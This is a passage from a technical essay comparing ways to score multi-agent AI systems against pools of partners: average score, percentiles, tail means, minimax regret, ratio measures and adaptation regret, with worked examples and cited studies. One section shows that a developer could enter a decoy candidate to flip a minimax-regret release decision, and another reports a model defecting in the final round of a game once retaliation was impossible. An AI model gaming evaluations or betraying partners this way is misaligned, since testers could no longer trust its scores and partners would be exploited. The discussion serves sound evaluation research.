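The tester only needs to judge whether the share of partners who are exploiters will be below 32%, between 32% and 59%, or above 59%. A tester who can't choose between 2% and 15% doesn't need to, because Agent A wins throughout that range. A tester who thinks the share lies between 20% and 50% can rule out B and has a reason to look for better evidence before choosing between A and C. A mistake close to a threshold also has little effect on the average score. At 35%, choosing A instead of C lowers it by about one point.

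These thresholds assume that the other three partners are equally common, which the tester may not know either. Agent A's advantage over C is 15 points with the cooperative partner and 10 with each of the other two, so the two agents tie when exploiters make up between 29% and 37.5% of partners, depending on the mix of the other three. The tie between C and B depends more on that mix and can fall anywhere from 40% to 70%. Whatever the mix, A is the best choice when exploiters are below 29%, and B when they are above 70%.

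Some comparisons have no threshold, because one agent does better with every partner and so wins under any weights. Zawadzki and colleagues found such a case when they played 11 algorithms against one another in 600 different games. One of them, minimax-Q, plays to maximise its worst-case payoff. Another algorithm scored higher than minimax-Q against every opponent in the pool, so no choice of opponent weights could have put minimax-Q first. Minimax-Q's lowest score against any of these opponents was also worse than the other algorithm's.

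Benchmark designers can run the same kind of check on their own weights. Xie and colleagues recalculated their ranking with four other ways of weighting behaviour, reasoning and communication. The new rankings largely agreed with the original (rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.93, where 1 means identical), and the top three models stayed the same. Doing this for the weights on opponent types requires each model's scores against each type, which the paper's tables don't give.

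### Comparable units

Averaging scores across partners requires a point with one partner to be worth as much as a point with another. For this reason, Zawadzki and colleagues rescaled the rewards in every game to run from 0 to 1. This stops games with large payoffs from dominating the total, but it also means treating a game with small stakes as equally important as one with large stakes.

Multiplying every agent's score with one partner by a constant can change the ranking by average score, but adding a constant can't, which is why average regret gives the same ranking as average score. Suppose the tester rescales each column of the running table as Melting Pot does, so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. This divides the cooperative column by 50, the hard bargainer's by 30, the erratic partner's by 20 and the exploiter's by 40, which has the same effect on the ranking as dividing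 the weights by those numbers. A and C now tie when exploiters are 38% of partners, instead of 32%. If exploiters are 35% of partners, C has a higher average than A on the raw scores but a lower one on the rescaled scores.

### The spread behind the average

When about 45% of partners are exploiters, Agents A and B both average 40, so the average does not distinguish them. But B scores 40 with every partner, while A scores between 60 and 90 with just over half its partners and 0 with the rest.

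An agent's scores can vary widely around its average. The winner in the experiment by Zawadzki and colleagues was Q-learning, a simple method that learns what each action tends to earn without modeling the opponent. It averaged 0.714, while an algorithm that chose its actions at random averaged 0.480, which was within one standard deviation of the winner. Resampling the data showed that Q-learning's mean was reliably higher, but its individual results were widely scattered and depended substantially on the opponent. Q-learning was the best choice, or statistically tied for best, against eight of the eleven algorithms.

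Zawadzki and colleagues also noted that Q-learning's rewards had the strongest negative skew, and counted this in its favour because it meant that high rewards were more common than low ones. A tester worried about rare failures could count it against the algorithm, because negative skew also means that the long tail is on the low side, which can be assessed directly with tail measures.

An average can also hide variation within a single episode. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the model Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Its cooperation rate was 90%, the same as if it had defected once at random.

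## Scoring by percentiles and tail means

In an average, Agent A's good results offset its zero with the exploiter, while a worst-case score excludes the good results. A tester who wants something in between can look at the worst part of an agent's results, say the worst tenth. The *percentile score* is the score at the upper edge of that part, and the *tail mean* is the mean of the scores inside it. Financial analysts apply both to losses and call them *value at risk* and *conditional value at risk* (CVaR, also known as *expected shortfall*).

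Percentiles and tail means both depend on the partner weights. Suppose half of all partners are cooperative, 30% are hard bargainers, 15% are erratic and 5% are exploiters. The average scores are 75 for Agent A, 64.25 for Agent C and 40 for Agent B.

### Calculating the two scores

*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives definitions that also work for a few partners with unequal weights. For a chosen share α, the percentile score *q*(α) is the lowest score *x* such that the agent scores *x* or less with at least a share α of its partners.

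Agent A scores 0 with 5% of partners and 60 or less with 20%, so its 3rd percentile is 0 and its 10th percentile is 60. Its 5th percentile is 0 under this definition, but 60 under a common alternative that requires a share of *more* than α.

For the tail mean, the cut-off may fall in the middle of one partner's weight, and only the part inside the tail should count. Agent A's worst tenth consists of the exploiter's full 5% and 5 of the erratic partner's 15 percentage points, so its tail mean is (5 × 0 + 5 × 60)/10 = 30. In general,

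tail mean = [Σ β(σ) *U*(π, σ) − (*W* − α) *q*(α)] / α,

where the sum covers every partner with whom the agent scores *q*(α) or less, and *W* is the total weight of those partners. The second term removes the excess weight.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 3rd percentile | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| 10% tail mean | 30 | 40 | 37.5 |

The agents rank A, C, B by the 10th percentile, but B, C, A by both the 3rd percentile and the 10% tail mean. Without the correction for excess weight, averaging all the scores at or below the 10th percentile would give 45 for A, 43.75 for C and 40 for B, which puts A first again.

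Acerbi and Tasche also show that the tail mean is the average of all the percentile scores from 0 up to α. At α = 100%, it is therefore the ordinary average. As α shrinks, the tail mean falls or stays the same, and it equals the worst-case score once α is no larger than the weight of the worst partner with nonzero weight. For Agent A, this happens at α = 5%.

### Beyond the cut-off

The 10th percentile is the best result in the worst tenth, so it takes no account of how bad the other results in that tenth are. If Agent A's result with an exploiter were −550 instead of 0, its 10th percentile would still be 60, but its 10% tail mean would drop from 30 to −245. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) write in *Expected Shortfall* that the percentile gives the minimum loss in the worst cases, when the natural thing to ask for is the expected loss.

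Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an extreme example. A robot can choose between two options whose costs depend on chance:

| Probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of first option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of second option | 1 | 1.99 | 10,000,000,000 |

If the robot compares the costs at the edge of the worst 30% of cases, it picks the second option, which costs 1.99, over the first, which costs 2. But the tail mean, the average cost across those worst cases, is billions lower for the first option.

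Percentiles are still useful for limiting how often an agent fails. Requiring a 10th percentile of at least 50, for example, means that the agent must score below 50 with fewer than 10% of its partners. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for all-or-nothing events such as collisions. Percentiles, like the worst-case score, also require only that scores can be ranked, whereas a tail mean is meaningful only if the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful.

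### The argument from diversification

The literature on financial risk has another objection to percentiles. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it has them all. Three of them are easy to translate from losses to scores:

- An agent that does at least as well with every partner never gets a lower result.
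- Adding a constant to every score adds that constant to the result.
- Multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies the result by it.

Percentiles and tail means both satisfy these, but some other popular measures don't. For example, Majumdar and Pavone show that adding the variance to the average cost can make a robot prefer a controller whose cost is never lower than another's and sometimes higher, because it varies less.

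The fourth property, *subadditivity*, means that the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks. Percentiles can violate it. Acerbi and Tasche use the example of two bonds that never default together. If each has a 4% chance of defaulting and losing 100, the percentile loss on each at the 5% level is 0, because the default lies beyond the cut-off. An investor who holds both has an 8% chance of losing 100, so the percentile loss on the pair is 100, and diversifying seems to add risk. The tail mean of the losses is 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160.

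The tail mean is always subadditive, and Acerbi and Tasche's earlier paper has a short proof. In the worst 5% of cases for the pair, each bond's average loss can't exceed its average loss in its own worst 5%, so the pair's tail mean can't exceed the sum of the two bonds' tail means.

This matters to a bank regulator who sets each branch's capital separately and wants the total to be enough for the whole bank. Its relevance to scoring agents is less clear. Majumdar and Pavone apply the axioms to robots only after assuming costs are in money. They imagine an agency that makes every owner deposit enough to cover the damage a robot might do. Two robots together then need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, and may need less because one may do well when the other fails. But Majumdar and Pavone doubt this reasoning fits every task. A humanoid robot's cost function might combine its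 torso tilt with its gaze error, and since the robot can't do one task without the other, there are no separate risks to add up.

A tester choosing one of three bargaining agents doesn't add up their scores either, but one version of the argument doesn't involve money. Suppose two agents each score 0 with 4% of partners and 60 with the rest, and they fail with different partners. If a firm tosses a coin before each episode to decide which agent to send, it averages 30 with the 8% of partners who defeat one of the agents and 60 with everyone else. The 5th percentile is 60 for either agent alone but 30 for the mixture, while the 5% tail mean rises from 12 to 30. So an agent can get a higher percentile score by concentrating its failures on a few partners. It is debatable whether the mixture is better, because it fails in 4% of episodes, like each agent alone, and only spreads these failures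 over more partners.

Not everyone in finance accepts subadditivity. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* points out that a subadditive rule can let two insurers hold less capital after a merger than they held separately, which may increase the risk of a shortfall. It defends the percentile as a capital requirement. For most agent evaluations, the better reason to prefer the tail mean is that it reflects how bad the failures are.

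An agent can also meet a tail-mean requirement in each of two markets but fail it when the markets are pooled. Suppose the agent needs a 20% tail mean of at least 50. In one market it scores 50 with every partner, and in the other it scores 0 with 10% of partners and 100 with the rest. Its tail mean is 50 in both, so it passes in each. But if the markets are equally large and the tester pools them, the worst 20% of partners are the 5% with whom it scores 0 and another 15% with whom it scores 50, so the tail mean is only 37.5. Majumdar and Pavone describe the same problem in planning, where a plan can look too risky at the start even though it would look acceptable after the first step, however that step turned out. This can't happen with a percentile, because an agent that scores below 50 with fewer than 20% of partners in each market also does so in the two combined.

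### Five agents and 432 attackers

A recent experiment with simulated robots shows how an average can hide rare failures. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared five agents under 432 learned attacks. The attackers are partners only by analogy, because they don't take part in the task. They alter the robot's observations, within a fixed limit, so that it acts on slightly wrong information about its own state. Each attacker learns which action would harm the robot most, then looks for a small change in the observations that pushes the robot towards that action.

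How well an attacker learns depends on its training settings, so Andam and colleagues trained one attacker for every combination of values for five settings, including the learning rates of its two networks. This gave 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 432 attackers.

Agent 1 had the highest mean and median returns, even though some attackers made it fail catastrophically. Andam and colleagues judged Agent 5 the most robust because it had no such failures. The median is the 50th percentile, so it isn't affected by how badly an agent does against the worse half of the attackers. When the tail mean covers 100% of the returns, it equals the mean and puts Agent 1 first. When it covers a small enough percentage, it approaches the lowest return, so it must put Agent 5 ahead of Agent 1. Andam and colleagues recommend the minimum or the tail mean for this reason.

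They also compared six training methods, this time using 2,328 attackers of three kinds against each agent. On two of three simulated robots, their own method, Advis, had the highest tail mean at every percentage from 1% to 10%. On the third, a two-legged walker, Advis beat a rival method, SA-Reg, at 2% and below, but SA-Reg did better above 2%. Advis's lowest return on the walker was 2,155 and SA-Reg's was 401, so a tester who looked only at the minimum would have missed SA-Reg's advantage over a slightly larger tail.

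These tails cover attackers rather than individual episodes. For each attacker, Andam and colleagues report the *interquartile mean* over 1,000 episodes, which drops the best and worst quarters. An agent could therefore fail badly in up to a quarter of its episodes against an attacker without affecting the score. If single bad failures matter, the tester should take the tail over episodes.

The percentages are also shares of a grid of training settings, not of the attackers a robot is likely to meet. Another 432 settings that produced harmless attackers would have doubled the grid, and the worst 5% of the larger grid would have been the worst 10% of the original. A tester also can't pick out the strongest attackers once and reuse them for every agent, because when Andam and colleagues listed the strongest 5% against each of six agents, the lists had little in common.

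### Choosing the percentage

Andam and colleagues suggest using a small percentage when even rare failures are unacceptable, and a larger one when ordinary performance matters too. This advice still allows a wide range of percentages, and in the running example the choice of percentage can put any of the three agents first.

| Share in the tail | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
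| 5% or less | 0 | 40 | 25 | B |
| 10% | 30 | 40 | 37.5 | B |
| 15% | 40 | 40 | 41.7 | C |
| 20% | 45 | 40 | 43.8 | A |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 53.5 | A |
| 100% | 75 | 40 | 64.3 | A |

Nothing in the mathematics favours 10% over 20%, but the tester doesn't need an exact figure. Agent B comes first below 12.5%, C between 12.5% and 17.5%, and A above that, so the tester only needs to know which range is appropriate. Publishing the tail mean at many percentages, as Andam and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own.

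The choice of level matters more for percentiles than for tail means, because percentiles can jump. Agent B has the highest percentile score at levels up to 5%, and Agent A has the highest at every level above that. Small errors in the weights can also make a percentile jump. Agent A's 5th percentile is 60 if exploiters make up 4% of partners and 0 if they make up 6%, while its 10% tail mean falls only from 36 to 24.

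One way to make the percentage less arbitrary is to connect it to doubts about the weights. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure equals the worst average over some set of possible weights. For the tail mean, this set contains all weights that make no partner more than 1/α times as common as the tester assumed. The 10% tail mean is therefore the lowest average an agent could have if any partner might be up to ten times as common as expected. A tester who thinks the estimates could be wrong by a factor of five would use 20%. This is a cautious standard, since it allows all the bad partners to be more common at once and the good ones to disappear. (The related *k-of-N* measure averages the *k* lowest of *N* randomly drawn cases.)

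Another approach is to ask the people who bear the risk. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few, and suggests letting each patient decide. Majumdar and Pavone propose learning a measure from how people judge risks in the task at hand. The measure need not be a single tail mean, because a weighted average of tail means at different percentages is also coherent. For example, weighting the overall average and the 10% tail mean equally gives 52.5 for Agent A, 50.9 for C and 40 for B. But if the tail mean counts for three quarters, C comes first, so the tester has to justify the weights instead of the percentage.

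Very small percentages also make the estimate unreliable, because few test results fall in the tail. With four equally weighted partners, any tail of 25% or less contains only the worst one.

A degenerate partner can also distort the tail mean, though less than it distorts the worst case. Suppose the stonewaller, with whom every agent scores 0, makes up 5% of partners, and the shares of the other four shrink in proportion. Agent C had the highest 15% tail mean without the stonewaller, but with it Agent B leads by 26.7 to 25.4. The stonewaller takes up a third of the tail, so exploiters make up a larger share of the rest than before.

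## Scoring by regret

A tail mean still uses raw scores, so a partner with whom nobody can do well counts against every agent. Regret instead measures how far an agent falls short of *V*(σ), the best achievable score with partner σ. An agent's largest regret is

*R*(π) = the maximum of *V*(σ) − *U*(π, σ) over all partners σ in the pool.

Minimax regret picks the agent with the smallest *R*(π). In the running table, this is Agent C, whose *R*(π) is 15, compared with 40 for A and 50 for B.

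The best argument for the rule is that, for any distribution of partners, an agent's average score is at most *R*(π) points below that of the best agent for that distribution. This follows because an agent's average regret can't exceed its largest regret, and no agent can average more than Σ β(σ) *V*(σ). Agent C stays within 15 points of the best candidate whatever the mix of partners. Agent A can fall 40 points behind if every partner is an exploiter, and Agent B can fall 50 points behind if every partner is cooperative. The maximin rule instead guarantees a minimum average score, which is 40 for Agent B but only 25 for Agent C.

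### Partners with whom every agent fails

The stonewaller reduced all three worst-case scores to 0, but it does not affect minimax regret because every agent has zero regret when paired with it.

This is an advantage in training. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study training in which an adversary chooses an agent's practice environments. An adversary that minimises the agent's score tends to choose impossible environments, which teach the agent nothing. One that maximises regret avoids them, because even the best agent does badly there and regret is therefore low. It also avoids environments that the agent has already mastered.

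But in a release decision the same feature can hide a serious failure. Suppose the tester adds an impostor who pretends to be the user's bank and asks for account details, and all three agents hand them over. A and C score 5 with this partner, so their regret is 0, while B scores 0, so its regret is 5. The largest regrets are still 40, 50 and 15, and Agent C still wins. These figures don't reflect the failure all three agents share, whereas the worst-case scores do, since none is now higher than 5.

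Perhaps a better agent would refuse, but nobody has built one. Or perhaps no agent could do better with this partner. Zero regret is then correct, since choosing another agent wouldn't help, but the tester can still decide to release nothing. The tester can include this option by adding a row to the table. If users who bargain for themselves score 50 with every partner, including the impostor, the regrets are as follows.

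| Regret | Cooperative | Hard bargainer | Erratic | Exploiter | Impostor | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Agent B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent C | 15 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| No release | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Under minimax regret, the best choice is now to release nothing. Without the impostor, it would have been Agent C, whose largest regret would have been 25. A tester who cannot add a row like the impostor's also needs to set a minimum raw score.

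### Adding a candidate nobody would choose

The extra row also raised the three agents' regrets with the exploiter, because the best score in that column went from 40 to 50. Even a very bad new candidate can have this effect. Suppose Agent D scores 100 with the erratic partner and 0 with the other three partners in the original table.

| Largest regret | Without Agent D | With Agent D |
|---|---|---|
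| Agent A | 40 | 40 |
| Agent B | 50 | 60 |
| Agent C | 15 | 50 |
| Agent D | – | 90 |

The best score with the erratic partner rises from 60 to 100, so C's regret with that partner rises from 10 to 50. A's rises from 0 to 40, but A already had a regret of 40 with the exploiter. The choice therefore moves from C to A.

Almost nobody would release Agent D. If the other three partners were equally common, it would have the highest average only if more than 57% of all partners were erratic. Yet adding it to the comparison reverses the choice between A and C, whose scores haven't changed. Decision theorists describe this as minimax regret violating the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The worst-case score, the average, the percentile and the tail mean all satisfy this condition because each depends only on the agent's own row. Average regret also satisfies it because it always ranks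 the agents in the same order as the average score.

This makes the rule open to manipulation. Any newcomer that scores above 90 with the erratic partner will move the choice from C to A, so a developer who wants A released could build a specialist for that partner and enter it as a candidate. A newcomer changes nothing unless it beats the existing candidates with at least one partner.

A defender of the rule could reply that Agent D is relevant because it shows that an agent can score 100 with the erratic partner. A tester who had known this from the start would have chosen Agent A. On this view, the mistake was to treat 60 as the best achievable score just because no candidate had done better.

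### The best candidate or the best possible agent

The natural remedy is to define *V*(σ) as the best score that any possible policy could achieve with the partner. Adding Agent D then makes no difference, because it doesn't change what is possible. This also reveals the failure with the impostor. If refusing to give the details would score 80, the three candidates have regrets of 75, 80 and 75.

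When regret is measured against the best response to each partner, the choice of agent no longer depends on which candidates enter. But the tester has to estimate how well that best response would score, usually by training an agent with that partner alone. Training may not find the best policy, so apart from random error, the estimate can only be too low, which understates regret. If the estimate is further off for some partners than for others, the ranking can also change. For example, if a score of 100 is possible with the erratic partner but the training run reaches only 60, the tester will choose Agent C, whereas a better training run would have led to Agent A.

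Wang and colleagues checked the best responses produced by their training method, ROTATE, by training new ones with twice the training budget for five partners in each of two games. In a simple foraging game, the old and new scores were nearly the same. In one Overcooked kitchen, the new scores were only 0.9 points higher on average, but the differences with individual partners were large. With one partner, the new best response scored 136.8 and the old one 113.4, while with another, the new one scored 149.3 and the old one 178.4. A delivered dish is worth 20 points, so an estimate of regret could be off by more than the value of a dish. The small average difference suggests that neither set was better overall, but both may have fallen well short of the true optimum.

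In a different kitchen, the estimated regret was negative from the ninth round of training onwards, which means the supposed best response scored lower than the agent it was trained to beat. When testing finished agents, Wang and colleagues raise their estimate of the best-response score whenever any agent beats it. This makes the estimate more accurate, but adding a new agent can again change the other agents' results.

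### How ROTATE trains against regret

ROTATE trains agents for *ad hoc teamwork*, which means working with teammates they have never met. Wang and colleagues call regret in a team with a shared reward *cooperative regret*. ROTATE tries to minimise the largest cooperative regret an agent has with any *competent* teammate, meaning one that reaches some minimum score when paired with its best response.

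Even with competent teammates, zero regret may be impossible. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents each take one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they take different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. As with the two partners in the corridor, the best an agent can do is toss a coin, which gives it a regret of ½ with each teammate if success is worth 1. The best response to each teammate always succeeds because it has to work with only that teammate. So a large regret doesn't always mean that a better agent exists.

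Looking for teammates who maximise regret can also produce bad teammates. In another of their examples, the agent chooses a row, the teammate chooses a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 1 |
| Bottom | 5 | 0 |

If the teammate plays left, the agent gets 5 whatever it does, so its regret is 0. If the teammate plays right, an agent that plays top with probability *p* has a regret of 1 − *p*. A teammate who wants to maximise regret therefore plays right, and the team gets at most 1 point instead of 5. Regret is always zero with a partner who makes the agent's choice irrelevant, but it can be positive with a partner who ruins the result and still leaves the agent's choice a small effect.

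ROTATE counters this by rewarding teammates for being competent. In the simplest version, a teammate maximises

regret + λ × (score with its best response),

where λ is a positive weight. In the example, playing left is worth 5λ and playing right is worth (1 − *p*) + λ, so any λ above ¼ is enough to make the teammate play left.

Wang and colleagues prove a general bound. Let *V* be the chosen teammate's score with its best response, *V*ₘₐₓ the highest such score any teammate could have, and *U*ₘᵢₙ the lowest score any teammate could hold the agent to. Regret is never negative, so the teammate with the highest *V* would get at least λ*V*ₘₐₓ from the formula, and the chosen teammate must get at least as much. Its regret is at most *V* − *U*ₘᵢₙ. It follows that *V* − *U*ₘᵢₙ + λ*V* ≥ λ*V*ₘₐₓ, and therefore

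*V* ≥ (λ*V*ₘₐₓ + *U*ₘᵢₙ) / (λ + 1).

The bound can be very conservative. If the agent always plays bottom and the designer wants teammates capable of at least 4 points, the bound gives λ = 4, although any value above ¼ would be enough.

The bound measures competence only from the start of the game, so a teammate can satisfy it and still sabotage play later. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. It scores well with a partner who keeps its distance, so it counts as competent, but if it stops in a narrow corridor, nobody can finish a dish. A teammate trained to maximise regret could learn to stop only in situations that its best response never reaches. The rational partners of Lauffer and colleagues can have the same problem, since a partner may be a best response to some player and still sabotage situations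 that player never reaches. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from all the situations that arise in training, whether the teammate is playing with its best response or with the agent.

In one small game, two players earn 1 point when they both choose heads or both choose tails, and nothing when they differ. Either can also choose sabotage, which subtracts 1 point and ends the game. Teammates trained on plain regret were almost certain to choose sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations. Rewarding competence from the start of the game helped, but even with λ = 5 the average probability of sabotage was 0.21. Rewarding competence in every situation, with a moderate weight, reduced it to zero.

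The full method repeats two steps. First, it holds the agent fixed and trains a new teammate, together with a best response, to maximise the formula. Then it adds the teammate to a growing collection and trains the agent with teammates drawn at random from that collection.

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods on the foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates per task. The table shows ROTATE, CoMeDi (the best of the other six overall, which trains an agent with a varied set of teammates), and a method whose teammates simply try to minimise the agent's score. The last three columns give the agent's score with its worst teammate, as a share of the estimated best score with that teammate.

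| Task | Mean: ROTATE | Mean: CoMeDi | Mean: hostile training | Lowest: ROTATE | Lowest: CoMeDi | Lowest: hostile training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of food eaten) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 19.0 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 107.9 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
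| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 77.9 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

ROTATE had the highest mean of all seven methods on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. In that kitchen each cook can work alone, so an agent that has learned to expect no help does well. In the foraging game and in Forced Coordination, where agents must cooperate to score, the hostile training did worse than any other method.

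Hostile training also led to a lower worst score than ROTATE on five of the six tasks, although it trains directly for the worst case. Its teammates probably gave the agent too little practice at cooperating. But these results are weak evidence of how ROTATE would do with an exploiter, because the test teammates were all meant to be competent, and Wang and colleagues describe some of those in Asymmetric Advantages as only somewhat adversarial. ROTATE's worst scores are not high either. In Cramped Room, it got only about a third of the possible score with its worst teammate.

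In three of the kitchens, agents did better with unfamiliar teammates when the training teammates' reward for competence was moderate, so making those teammates as cooperative as possible was not always best. The loophole also mattered less in these tasks than in the sabotage game. Just rewarding competence from the start of the game narrowed the gap to full ROTATE on four of the six tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with a teammate that imitates human play. Across the five kitchens, ROTATE scored 0.61 to 0.87 of what two copies of the imitator score together. CoMeDi was slightly better in two kitchens but fell to 0.43 in another, and hostile training fell to 0.25 in its worst kitchen.

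### Partners an agent can't tell apart

ROTATE searches for teammates that cause high regret, but it doesn't train the agent only with the one that causes the most. The agent may be unable to reduce its regret with that teammate, as in the two-object task, and would then stop improving. Beukman and colleagues describe this problem for environments rather than partners, and call it *regret stagnation*.

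Their main example is a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and gets 1 for guessing right and −1 for guessing wrong. Guessing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1, and no agent can guarantee less. The agent may also face ordinary mazes, where it can see enough to find the goal and can earn up to 0.9. Its regret there can't exceed 0.9, even if it never finds the goal. An adversary that maximises regret therefore always chooses the T-shaped mazes, and the agent never learns to solve the others. The agent still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret is as small as possible.

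Beukman and colleagues showed the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the agent can see which lever is correct, it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing then earns about −9.7 on average, so regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can be at most 2. Agents trained on the cases with the highest regret almost never practised with visible answers and did badly on them.

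Their solution is to apply minimax regret repeatedly:

1. Find the agent with the smallest largest regret, and note which environments the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those environments.
3. Minimise the largest regret over the remaining environments, changing only what the agent does in other situations.
4. Repeat until no environments remain.

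The original guarantee still holds because nothing changes in the environments already used. The largest regret over the rest can't rise either, since the agent can always behave as before. In the lever game, an agent trained this way guessed equally well when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible. On four simulated walking robots, the method scored between 193 and 344, while ordinary regret training scored between −50 and 126. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no agent could remove, and they note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

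The same problem affects the scoring of finished agents. Suppose success with either teammate in the two-object task is worth 100. Suppose also that there is a third teammate, whom the agent can recognise immediately, and that the best possible score with this teammate is 40. Agents E and F both score 50 with each of the first two teammates, but with the third E scores 40 and F scores 0. Both have a largest regret of 50, so they tie under minimax regret, even though E does better with the third teammate and equally well with the others. If the tester sets aside the first two teammates, who look alike, and compares the agents on the third, E ranks higher because its regret is 0 and F's is 40.

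But this helps only when the first comparison is a tie. If E scored 51 with one of the look-alikes and 49 with the other, its largest regret would be 51 and F would rank first. Random error alone could produce a difference of that size, so a tester using this method should treat small differences as ties. The agent must also be able to recognise the third teammate in time. If it can't, any change in how it treats that teammate also changes how it treats the other two.

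### Ratios instead of differences

Some benchmarks divide the agent's score by the best achievable score instead of subtracting one from the other. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for *zero-shot coordination*, where an agent must work with unfamiliar partners without further training. Its measure, *best-response proximity*, is the interquartile mean of *U*(π, σ) / *V*(σ) across partners.

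With the best candidate's score as *V*(σ), the running table gives these ratios.

| | Cooperative | Hard bargainer | Erratic | Exploiter | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Agent B | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Agent C | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Agent C has the highest mean ratio, although A has the higher average score and the lower average regret. Dividing by *V*(σ) effectively changes the partner weights, as Melting Pot's rescaling does. A point with the exploiter counts for 1/40 and a point with the cooperative partner for 1/90, which favours the agent that does better with the exploiter. The interquartile mean gives Agent A a perfect score because it drops the lowest quarter of the results, which here is the result with the exploiter. ZSC-Eval recommends also publishing the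 spread of results, but the interquartile range can miss a failure with a few partners too.

Which partner counts as the agent's worst can also depend on whether the tester uses ratios or differences. If an agent scores 2 out of a possible 10 with one partner and 70 out of a possible 100 with another, the first partner is worse by ratio (0.2 against 0.7), but the second is worse by regret (30 against 8). A tester who wants to know how well an agent's skill carries over to new partners may prefer the ratio, while the difference is more relevant to a firm whose customers lose money with every lost point.

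A ratio also requires scores with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves all regrets the same, but raises Agent A's ratio with the exploiter from 0/40 to 10/50. With the stonewaller, the ratio of the original scores is 0/0, which is undefined. If the tester underestimates the best response, the ratio will be too high and the regret too low.

The ratio reveals weaknesses that raw scores can hide. When ZSC-Eval split its Overcooked partners into more and less skilled halves, the agents achieved a smaller share of the best possible score with the more skilled partners. A raw average could miss this because a good partner can raise the team's score even when the agent makes poor use of that partner.

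ZSC-Eval also compares its rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people. The rank correlations were 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in another. When the test partners were agents trained only with copies of themselves, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.10. However, these results mostly support ZSC-Eval's choice of partners rather than the ratio, and five methods in two kitchens are a small sample.

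### Agents that keep learning

All these measures assume that the agent's policy is frozen. If the agent continues to train while it plays with a partner, its score changes from game to game, and a tester may want to know how much it loses along the way. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, define *adaptation regret* for this purpose. Over *T* games with partner σ it is

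*T* × *V*(σ) − (the agent's expected total score over the *T* games).

They applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Each partner stayed fixed while the agent learned. They used 25 as *V*(σ) for every partner, although the partner's score with its best response would also work. As with average regret, the choice of *V*(σ) can't affect a ranking by the average over partners.

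The agents needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by other methods. Off-belief learning is among the strongest methods for playing with unfamiliar partners trained the same way, but its agents usually adapted no faster than those trained by a basic method in which each agent learns independently.

Nekoei and colleagues warn that the total can mislead because it combines an agent's starting level with its speed of learning. Suppose one agent scores 10 in each of its first 100 games and 24 from then on, while another scores 20 throughout. After 200 games their adaptation regrets are 1,600 and 1,000, so the agent that never improves looks better. After 1,000 games they are 2,400 and 5,000. The ranking reverses at 350 games, so it depends on how long the tester decides the agent will stay with each partner. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also report the scores at several stages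 of learning.

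## Where the partner weights come from

The average score, the percentile score and the tail mean all depend on the partner weights, which the examples so far have assumed. Most benchmarks give every partner in the pool equal weight. A tester can instead base the weights on records of past encounters, calculate them from the test results, or look for an agent that does acceptably under several plausible weightings.

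### Equal weights depend on the pool

With equal weights, Agent A comes first in the running table, averaging 55 against 52.5 for C and 40 for B. Suppose the tester collects bots from several sources and ends up with three exploiters that behave identically. The pool now has six partners, and the averages are 36.7 for A, 40 for B and 43.3 for C. Agent A drops from first to last, although no agent or partner behaves any differently. Agent C comes first when the pool contains two to four identical exploiters, and Agent B does when it contains five or more.

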